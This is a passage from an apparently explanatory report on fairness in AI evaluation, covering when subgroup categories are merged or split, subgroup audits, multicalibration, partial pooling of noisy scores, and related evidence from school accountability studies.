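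A classifier trained without a fairness constraint misclassified about 12% of the communities. The worst subgroup the Auditor found had an unfairness of 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap for a tenth of the communities. In their follow-up study, Kearns and colleagues report that the game could reduce this to less than 0.005, with the error rate rising to 16%. Removing all detectable unfairness raised the error rate to about 21%, still better than the 30% from predicting "low crime" everywhere.

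In the follow-up, the researchers also checked whether the Auditor had missed worse cases, since its regression method could only show that unfairness was at least as large as what it found. With just two protected attributes, they could check each of 400 subgroups. After about 1,300 rounds, the largest unfairness among them had fallen from 0.028 to less than 0.0028. This is reassuring for two attributes but is weaker evidence for 18. On a different dataset, about adults' incomes, the game had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, although it still produced usable compromises between accuracy and fairness.

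An audit of gaps can't replace an inequality-averse objective, because it doesn't measure how well off people are. A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies every constraint in the collection. Similarly, a developer could close the gap between Y and Z by lowering Y to 0.2. The developer can avoid this by using the audit to find the subgroups and then adding them to the list that the welfare objective scores.

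### Multicalibration

Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently developed a related requirement, *multicalibration*, for systems that predict probabilities. The predictions must be calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection, not just overall. Suppose a predictor gives everyone in the merged category a 30% chance of finding an answer unhelpful, when the true figures are 20% for Y and 70% for Z. It is perfectly calibrated for the category, because 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, but wrong about both subgroups, and badly so for Z. Any objective that relies on predicted welfare needs a prediction of 0.7 to mean the same for Y as for Z. But multicalibration concerns only the accuracy of predictions, so a system that serves Z badly can still satisfy it by predicting that outcome correctly.

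### Guarantees for overlapping groups

The October 2026 method by Brodkey and colleagues extends subgroup guarantees to training on people's preferences. It starts from the fact that a chatbot with user accounts can give different answers to different people. If no one belonged to more than one group, the developer could train a separate policy for each group. But a user may be a woman, a nurse and a Maltese speaker, and training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could mean 2ᴷ separate problems, most with very little data.

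Their algorithm instead keeps one *specialist* per group, which is a set of probabilities for choosing among the candidate answers to a prompt. Training goes through users one at a time:

1. The algorithm looks up the user's groups and mixes their specialists into a single set of probabilities.
2. The user compares two of the answers and picks the better one.
3. Every specialist whose group includes the user shifts towards answers that did well, and specialists that outperformed the mixture gain influence over later mixtures.

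The finished policy averages the mixtures from all the rounds. Brodkey and colleagues prove that, for every group on the list, no fixed set of probabilities would beat this policy by more than a small margin in that group's comparisons. The margin grows slowly with the number of groups, so listing a thousand groups instead of ten widens it only a little. It is wider for smaller groups, and for a group that is 1% of users it is about ten times as wide as for the whole population.

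Guaranteeing welfare from comparisons is harder, because a choice doesn't show how strongly someone prefers an answer. The guarantee weakens as people choose more consistently, since consistent choices look the same whether the preference is strong or slight. If people pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, each group eventually gets at least 92% of the welfare that its own best fixed mix of answers would give it. If they pick it 98% of the time, the guarantee falls to 48%. No method can do better in the worst case, but the guarantee improves when a group's members like the same answers.

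In the tests, groups did much better than this worst case. Besides the coffee experiment, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as 16 personas who differed in age, education, technical background and taste in writing. The worst group's ratio of available to actual welfare averaged 1.07 when the algorithm had the list of groups and 1.35 when it treated everyone as one group. Both experiments offered only a handful of options, and the second relied on a language model's ratings.

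Overlapping lists remove one reason for merging, because the developer can list Y, Z and the combined group. If the list contains only the combined group, the guarantee can hold without protecting Z. Brodkey and colleagues describe two equally common types of user who prefer different answers. Each user gets a benefit of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other, so every fixed mix of the two answers gives the population an average of 0.5. A policy that always gives the first answer therefore matches the benchmark, even though half of the users get no benefit.

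Because the benchmark compares each group with what that group could have had, not with other groups, it can also fail to identify the worst-off group. Suppose Z gets 0.20 and Y gets 0.80, while the best available mix would give Z 0.22 and Y 0.96. Z's ratio is then 1.10 and Y's is 1.20, so by this measure the system treats Y worse. A low ratio means a group is getting close to the best available answers, which may all be bad.

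Finally, the method requires each user's group memberships during training and again for every answer. A developer may not have that information, and some users will have good reasons not to give it.

### Publishing the categories and the spread

Changes to reporting have lighter data requirements. An evaluator who publishes the partition before seeing the results can't choose it to make them look better. The evaluator can still use some of the data to choose the groups. Brodkey and colleagues set aside about a tenth of the ratings to help choose the groups, then kept the groups fixed while testing on the rest. They also disclosed that they had seen the coffee data before. But publishing the partition in advance doesn't separate Z from Y if an old form has always grouped them together.

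Reporting the spread of welfare within each category would at least warn the reader. One option is the *mean log deviation*, which is the logarithm of a category's average welfare minus the average of the logarithms of its members' welfare. It is zero when all members are equally well off. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* recommends it for its simple arithmetic, since the within-category part of total inequality is the population-weighted average of the categories' mean log deviations.

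The mean log deviation within the merged category is 0.115. X has no measured spread, so inequality within categories comes to 0.057, compared with only 0.0001 between them. A reader given these figures would know that nearly all the inequality is inside the merged category, where the category's average hides it.

The figure can also be used to partly correct the score. Multiplying the category's average of 0.68 by e^(−0.115) gives its geometric mean, 0.61, which readers can use to calculate the correct total of 0.65 at p = 0. The evaluator doesn't have to publish separate figures for Y and Z, which may matter if Z is so small that individuals could be recognised. For other values of p, the evaluator could publish the equally distributed equivalent directly.

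The share of inequality that lies between categories is useful for following one partition over time, but not for comparing evaluations with different partitions. The handbook warns that this share may rise as the number of groups increases. In the running example, it is 0.2% with two categories and 100% with three, although each person's welfare is the same in both cases.

### Justifying the rule that combines the gaps

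Once an evaluator lists many subgroups, somebody still has to turn their figures into a verdict. Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, call the rule for doing so a *meta-metric*, a term they take from earlier work, and argue that most researchers use the worst gap by default without giving a reason. They break the rule into three choices:

- **Comparison:** whether to compare each subgroup with every other or with the average, and whether to use differences or ratios.
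- **Weighting:** whether some gaps count more. Weighting by sample size reduces noise, while weighting small subgroups more heavily makes them harder to overlook.
- **Aggregation:** whether to add up the gaps, take the largest, or count how many exceed a threshold, among other options.

To show that these choices matter, they compare several patterns of results for four subgroups in which the lowest figure is always 0.1 and the highest 0.9. The worst gap is 0.8 in each, so the default rule can't tell them apart. Three patterns of this kind, with evenly spaced values in the last, give the following results:

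| Subgroup figures | Average gap between pairs | Average distance from the mean | Pairs more than 0.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 0.9, 0.63, 0.37, 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 100% |

The last pattern is the fairest by distance from the mean and the least fair by the number of pairs that are far apart. The choice of rule also changes how real models rank. Monnier and colleagues trained seven standard classifiers on census income data and compared how often each correctly identified high earners in ten subgroups defined by sex and race. Each classifier was the fairest under at least one rule. One ranked first by the size of its largest gap and last by the number of gaps above a threshold.

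The more subgroups an evaluation lists, the more an evaluator can gain by choosing the rule after seeing the results, which complicates the advice to use finer categories. In simulations with 1,000 random sets of results, the rankings from different rules agreed fairly well when there were four subgroups (rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well when there were eight (0.49 to 0.79). An evaluator who publishes a fine partition in advance but leaves the rule open can no longer merge subgroups to suit the results, but can more easily find a rule that gives the ranking they want.

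Monnier and colleagues suggest starting from the pattern of disadvantage that would be worst in the setting. For predictions of reoffending, where an error can take away someone's liberty, they would count only large gaps. For income data, where the concern is widespread inequality, they would add up all the gaps. They offer these choices as illustrations and leave the moral argument to people who know the field.

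All the rules they consider give a perfect score when every subgroup gets the same result, even if that result is 0.1 for everyone. A power mean avoids this because it measures how well off people are as well as how unequal they are. But an evaluator has to choose the value of p, and can do so before or after seeing the results.

### What each remedy still misses

| Remedy | Data it needs | What it can still miss |
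|---|---|---|
| Same power mean inside categories | Welfare and weights for each subgroup | Differences inside the smallest measured unit |
| Worst-off fraction | Reliable welfare figures for each person | Groups smaller than the fraction |
| Subgroup audit | Each person's outcome and protected attributes | Small subgroups, and any that the attributes can't pick out |
| Guarantees for listed groups | Comparisons, plus group membership in training and in use | Unlisted groups, and groups with only bad options |
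| Advance publication and spread | The partition and rule before the results, then a measure of spread | Merges that predate the plan, and spread below the finest records |

The best choice depends mainly on what data the evaluator has. If finer records exist and only the published categories are coarse, using the same power mean throughout has almost no drawbacks and completely undoes the merge of Y with Z. If nobody recorded who belongs to Z but each person has given many ratings, the worst-off fraction will still include Z's members. If the evaluator has detailed attributes but only one noisy outcome per person, an audit is more promising, although it will probably miss a very small group.

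The hardest case, which is common in AI evaluation, is when the data contain one vote per person and a single broad label, as with LMArena voters who share a language. The evaluator then has no welfare figures to sort, no attributes to audit and no spread to publish, so the only remedy is to collect more data. Even the new data will omit people who have stopped using the system unless someone seeks them out.

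## When broad categories are justified

Dividing a broad category into smaller subgroups can reveal low welfare that the category hides, but it also makes the scores noisier. Suppose a system helps 70% of people in each of twenty subgroups, and an evaluator asks 50 people in each whether it helped them. The lowest of the twenty scores will be about 0.58 on average, so the system will seem to be failing one subgroup even though it helps all of them at the same rate. A developer following a max-min objective would then work on a subgroup picked by chance.

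### The lowest of many noisy scores

With 50 answers and a true rate of 0.7, a subgroup's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 0.065. The lowest of twenty such scores typically falls nearly two standard errors below the truth. If the evaluator has only 1,000 answers in all, every further split makes this worse:

| Subgroups, all truly at 0.7 | Answers from each | Expected lowest score |
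|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.32 |

Noise can also make ineffective work look successful. If a developer works on the subgroup that scored lowest by chance and then tests it again, its score should be about 0.70 even if the work achieved nothing. Noise can hide a real problem too. If one of the twenty subgroups has a true score of 0.6 and the rest have 0.7, that subgroup will have the lowest measured score only about 40% of the time.

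An evaluator who is worried about noise can choose a milder p and keep all twenty subgroups instead of merging them. At p = −1, noise of this size lowers the score by only about 0.006, compared with 0.12 under max-min.

Measures of the gap between groups have the same weakness as the minimum. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and tested six common measures of disparity. All six overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model treats languages less equally than age groups just because there are more of them.

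On average, the observed variance between groups equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' scores, so an evaluator can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. In the example of twenty equal subgroups, the observed variance and the sampling variance are both about 0.0042, so the estimated true variance is about zero.

Lum and colleagues applied a version of this correction to a classifier trained on census income data. The classifier had seemed to identify high earners at clearly different rates across racial groups, but after the correction the difference was no longer statistically significant. The same happened with age groups. This is only weak evidence that the groups fared equally, because one racial group made up just 0.9% of the test data, about 130 people.

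### One coin flip per subgroup

Noise matters most when a single low figure triggers a penalty. In *Racial Subgroup Rules in School Accountability Systems*, Kane and Staiger (2002) study a Californian scheme that paid schools for raising their test scores between 1999 and 2000. A school won only if the whole school and every large enough subgroup met its growth target. They compare this to flipping a coin for each subgroup and paying only the schools that get heads every time.

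Among the smallest fifth of elementary schools, 82% of those with one subgroup won an award, compared with 47% of those with four or more. Yet the more diverse schools had improved slightly more, by 36.0 points against 33.4. In schools with white, Black and Latino subgroups, these groups met their targets 83%, 87% and 90% of the time, respectively, but all three did so in only 69% of schools. If the groups' results had been independent of one another, all three would have met their targets in 65% of schools.

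A rule meant to protect minority students thus took money from the schools they attended. Kane and Staiger also compared minority students' scores in schools where their group was just large enough to count under the rule with scores in schools where it was slightly too small. They found no benefit from the rule in Texas or California, and concluded that subgroup targets do more harm than good.

Their evidence counts against penalties that depend on every subgroup passing, but much less against measuring subgroups. They point out that North Carolina published subgroup results without setting targets for them, and that its racial gap narrowed. They also suggest paying each school in proportion to the share of its students whose subgroups met their targets, which would remove most of the effect of chance without merging any subgroups. The same problem would arise if a language model had to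 pass a test in every language its developer reported, because a developer who tested thirty languages would fail more often than one who tested three.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a subgroup's own noisy score and the category average. *Partial pooling* mixes the two:

estimate = k × subgroup's score + (1 − k) × category average,

where k = T / (T + S). T is the true variance between subgroups, which the evaluator can estimate with the subtraction just described, and S is the sampling variance of this subgroup's score. Scoring every subgroup separately amounts to setting k at 1, and a full merge sets it at 0. Partial pooling lets the data decide where in between to be.

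Suppose the category average is 0.7, the subgroups' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, and one subgroup has a measured score of 0.5.

| Answers from the subgroup | k | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

If twenty subgroups are truly equal, T comes out close to zero and all the estimates move close to 0.7, so the false alarm largely disappears.

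The method is weakest for a small subgroup that the system really serves badly. If Z's measured score were 0.2 from ten answers, the same calculation would raise it to 0.54 and hide most of the problem. The evaluator should therefore publish the raw score and its margin of error next to the estimate.

The average that the estimate moves towards also matters. American education researchers have used partial pooling to make test results for small groups of students more stable. *Illuminating School Performance Measures*, from IES, the research arm of the US education department, describes a version that combines a subgroup's results in one school with the same subgroup's results across the state and in earlier years. English learners in a small school are therefore pooled with English learners elsewhere instead of with their better-served classmates. A developer could similarly adjust a model's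 score for Maltese speakers on one task using Maltese results on other tasks.

This approach can bring more people into an evaluation. In Pennsylvania, it would have let the state cut its minimum group size from 20 students to 10 while making the results more reliable. According to IES, 61% of schools would have had at least one more subgroup to report, and the number of multiracial students covered would have risen by 43%.

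*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) applies a related idea to AI systems, using regression to estimate the results for all subgroups together. This was considerably more accurate than scoring each subgroup alone, especially for small subgroups. However, a regression that simply added an effect of race to an effect of sex would miss the pattern in the example from Kearns and colleagues, where only black men and white women got a positive label. It would estimate a 50% rate of positive labels for all four groups. The paper recommends checking how well the regression fits the data, which should catch this error.

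### Pooling years before people

*How state ESSA accountability plans can shine a statistically sound light* (Gordon, 2017) describes a trade-off in reporting school results separately for each group of students. Separate figures reveal problems that an average hides, but a small group's rating depends on a few children, who may be identifiable. A high minimum group size avoids both risks by leaving many students out of the separate figures.

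Gordon used enrolment data from 26,710 elementary schools to calculate how many third graders would go uncounted if a state required at least 30 students per group.

| Share of third graders left out | No pooling | Grades 3–5 pooled | Two years pooled | Four groups pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 38.9% | 12.4% | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| Hispanic | 26.5% | 8.6% | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 76.1% | 55.5% | 60.8% | 37.0% |
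| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 76.8% | 51.7% | 58.9% | 15.2% |

The last column merges these four groups into one. For Black and Hispanic students, pooling the grades works better than merging the groups. Pooling grades can hide a difference between grades, and pooling years can hide a recent change, but neither hides one ethnic group's results behind another's. An evaluator of language models could likewise combine several months of votes on the same model, or several similar tasks, before combining languages.

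Only the merged category covers most students in the two smallest groups. Oregon accounted for this by using a combined group only in schools where no separate group reached the state's minimum of 20. Gordon describes the combined figure in those schools as a substitute for having no data, not for separate data. Oregon's rule still leaves a small group uncounted if another group in the same school reaches the minimum. Delaware used a combined group without the separate ones, and the federal government told it to revise its plan.

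Privacy is a weaker reason to merge subgroups than it appears. Gordon cites a federal report to argue that groups of ten are large enough to protect students, so the choice between a minimum group size of 10 and one of 30 is about reliability. Privacy also limits what an evaluator can publish more than what it can calculate.

### When coarse labels train a better model

In training, merging can sometimes help even the subgroups it merges. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, tested this with 2018 census data from California. They trained models to predict who had a high income and who took more than 20 minutes to get to work, using a standard neural network and five methods designed to make predictions fairer. Each method learned from the same people under three sets of labels:

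- Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group
- Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as two separate groups
- more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian

The researchers evaluated every model on the finest groups, whatever labels it had trained with. They measured the largest gap between any two of these groups in the true positive rate, meaning the average probability the model gave to people for whom the right answer was "yes". Training with the finest labels did not always produce the smallest gap. On the commuting task, the smallest gap was 0.03, with a margin of error of 0.01, and it came from the Learner and Auditor game of Kearns and colleagues, trained with two groups.

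Wang and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. When a group is small, a model may overfit to chance features of the few people in it. Or some groups may be so alike, for the purpose of the prediction, that the model does better by learning from them together. The experiment doesn't show which reason applied.

A second experiment shows how to check whether groups are alike in this sense. The researchers trained models on one group at a time, with equal amounts of data, and tested them all on Black women. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, with margins of error of 0.01 or 0.02.

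| Prediction | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Public health insurance | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Long commute | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 |

For income, the choice of whose data to train the model on made almost no difference, so a developer short of data on Black women could safely add other people's. For health insurance, a mixture of data on Black men and white women worked nearly as well as data on Black women. For commuting, the mixture did not match data on Black women as closely, although the results were somewhat noisy.

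Alloula and colleagues built misleading patterns into their training data, and their experiments help explain when training labels are useful. They tested four correction methods on four datasets. Dividing the data by sex, or by the equivalent attribute, did worse than no correction in 10 of the 16 combinations. In the worst case, the area under the ROC curve fell by 0.14.

Their explanation is that giving one sex more weight cannot remove the misleading pattern from the training data. The pattern held for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other in the training data, but for only half of each in the test data. However a method weights the two sexes, the pattern still holds for at least 80% of the weighted training data, so the model keeps relying on it. If the groups instead separate cases that follow the pattern from cases that break it, the right weights can lower that share to 50%, as in the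 test data.

For each grouping, the researchers calculated how close reweighting could bring the training data to the test data. For the two methods that work by reweighting, this closeness correlated strongly with performance (0.73 to 0.97). Having the right groups also mattered more than having clean labels. When the researchers corrupted half the labels for the useful groups, accuracy for the worse-served sex (or equivalent) averaged 0.74, compared with 0.69 when they divided the data by sex with every label correct.

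These results concern the groups used to train a model, and they don't justify evaluating it only on broad groups. Wang and colleagues advise evaluators to use the finest groups they can and to show error bars for small ones. They could not have discovered that training with two groups sometimes served the finer groups best if they had evaluated their models only on Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as a whole. Alloula and colleagues kept the same evaluation groups throughout and say they are not recommending different ones. A developer can treat the choice of training groups like any other setting and pick whichever gives the best score on the fine evaluation groups.

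### What a gap between subgroups can mean

Even a precisely measured gap between subgroups may not show unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible predictor will usually perform differently across subgroups if the subgroups themselves differ.

Suppose a diagnostic model is right about 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 60% of patients with borderline ones, and no model could do better with the same information. In one group, 80% of patients have clear symptoms, so the model is right 88% of the time. In another group, 50% have clear symptoms, so it is right about 78% of the time. The model's accuracy differs by about 10 points between the groups, even though it handles any two patients with the same symptoms alike.

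To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues use standardisation, reweighting the whole population to match a subgroup's mix of some variable. In the example, matching the mix of symptoms removes the gap. But the right variable depends on why the groups differ. Matching on patients' recorded features works only if people with the same features have the same risk in every group. If their risks differ, including group membership in the model will generally improve its predictions.

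In the census data, knowing people's race and ethnicity improved predictions of public insurance coverage for nearly every group. It helped less in predicting income, where the recorded features explained more of the gaps.

Equal scores can also mislead, because the data may be wrong in the same way as the model. Suppose a clinic diagnoses nearly everyone in Y who has a disease but only half of those in Z. A model that learns to predict the clinic's diagnoses could score equally well for both groups and still miss half of the sick people in Z. Pfohl and colleagues explain that nobody can detect such errors from the records without knowing how the records are wrong. A poor model can also pass the reweighting test by being equally bad for similar people in every group.

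None of this makes it safer to merge the groups. A patient with a missed illness is badly off even if no model could have caught it, so the low figure still belongs in a welfare score. The explanation does change the remedy, because more training won't help a model that already makes the best use of its information, while a new medical test might. It may also suggest a better way to divide the patients. In the example, the two groups differ by 10 points, but patients with clear and borderline symptoms differ by 35, so the original groups also hid the patients the model served worst.

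### Where to stop splitting

Any subgroup can be divided again. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with six options for religion, seven for race, 20 for country of origin and three for sexual orientation. These options make 2,520 combinations, and the paper objects that nobody has said where to stop dividing.

Splitting categories as far as possible leaves one person in each. If each person gives one yes-or-no answer, every category scores 0 or 1, and max-min gives a score of 0 to any system that fails anyone.

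One rule for when to stop dividing categories is to list only groups that are large enough to measure. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this can leave a small group unprotected however badly a system treats it. Percentages are a poor way to apply the rule. New York's hiring law lets auditors leave out groups below 2% of the data, but with 100,000 applicants, that could exclude a group of almost 2,000 people, which is large enough to measure.

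The number needed also depends on the size of the problem. To measure a score near 0.7 to within 5 points takes about 320 answers. But ten answers from Z would on average include only two successes, and a group truly at 0.7 would do that badly only about once in 630 samples. (With a hundred groups of ten, at least one would do so by chance about 15% of the time, so a surprising result calls for a second sample.)

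Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues for starting from the setting instead of a list of attributes. On this view, the regress is a serious problem "only in the abstract", because only some differences are relevant to a particular use of a system. Wang's example is a chatbot that teaches introductory algebra. Learning ability is probably the most important division, since students who learn differently need different help. Age matters because the chatbot has to suit teenagers without talking down to adults, and race may matter because culturally familiar word problems can help students learn. Marital status probably doesn't matter. An evaluator would combine these attributes only if they had a specific reason to expect a problem.

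Context can also show that a boundary is in the wrong place. Wang describes a test for discrimination by language models that compares people over 60 with people under 60, although the main US law against age discrimination at work protects people aged 40 and over. Moving the boundary would fix this more directly than adding more age groups.

Experts can list only the differences they already know about. Without relying on a theory about men with a high body mass index, a clustering algorithm found that an X-ray model often failed them. Wang accepts that expertise is a useful but not definitive guide. An evaluator can use context to choose the groups that the objective always scores, and a search to look for others.

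A further rule is to use groups that the affected people recognise as their own. This guards against insulting people, as when an algorithm assigns a non-binary person a gender they don't identify with. The rule can also favour broad groups. According to Wang and colleagues, "Asian Pacific Islander" began in the late 1960s as a political alliance. People may therefore value the broad category and still need different things from a school or hospital. Recognition is a good reason to report a figure for the whole group, but not a good reason to leave out figures for its subgroups.

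Recording personal attributes can also put people at risk. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could expose them to persecution. Leaving the attribute out may then be right, even though the evaluator can't tell how well the system serves the people at risk.

### A test for a merge

Taken together, these arguments suggest four questions to ask about any merge:

1. **Does the merged figure replace something better?** A combined group is easier to defend where the alternative is to count nobody, as in Oregon, and where pooling years or tasks would not be enough.
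2. **How much variation is left after subtracting noise?** The approximation derived earlier turns the remaining variance into a rough estimate of what the merge hides.
3. **Could the data have revealed a serious difference?** With ten answers from each of two subgroups, a true gap of 0.2 would be statistically significant only about one time in six.
4. **Would any decision change if the subgroups were separate?** If a different system would win, or a different group would get priority, the merge is affecting people as well as the report.

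Suppose an evaluator has 50 answers from each subgroup in the running example, and the measured scores happen to match the true ones.

| | X with Y | Y with Z |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Variance inside the category | 0.0025 | 0.0576 |
| Variance expected from noise alone | 0.0018 | 0.0010 |
| Estimated hidden loss at p = −1 | 0.001 | 0.083 |
| 95% range for the true gap | −0.07 to 0.27 | 0.44 to 0.76 |

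Merging X with Y is defensible under population weights. Chance could easily produce a gap of 0.10, and even if the true gap were 0.27, the merge would hide only about 0.024. The evaluator can use the merged category to compare systems whose scores differ by clearly more than 0.024, but should separate the groups when the scores are closer.

Merging Y with Z is not justified. Noise explains almost none of the difference between them, the approximation again understates the loss, and the merge reverses the choice between the two policies considered earlier.

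If the records never separated Y from Z, the evaluator can't answer the second question. That doesn't count in favour of merging them, and a small survey asking people which group they belong to would be a cheap way to find out.
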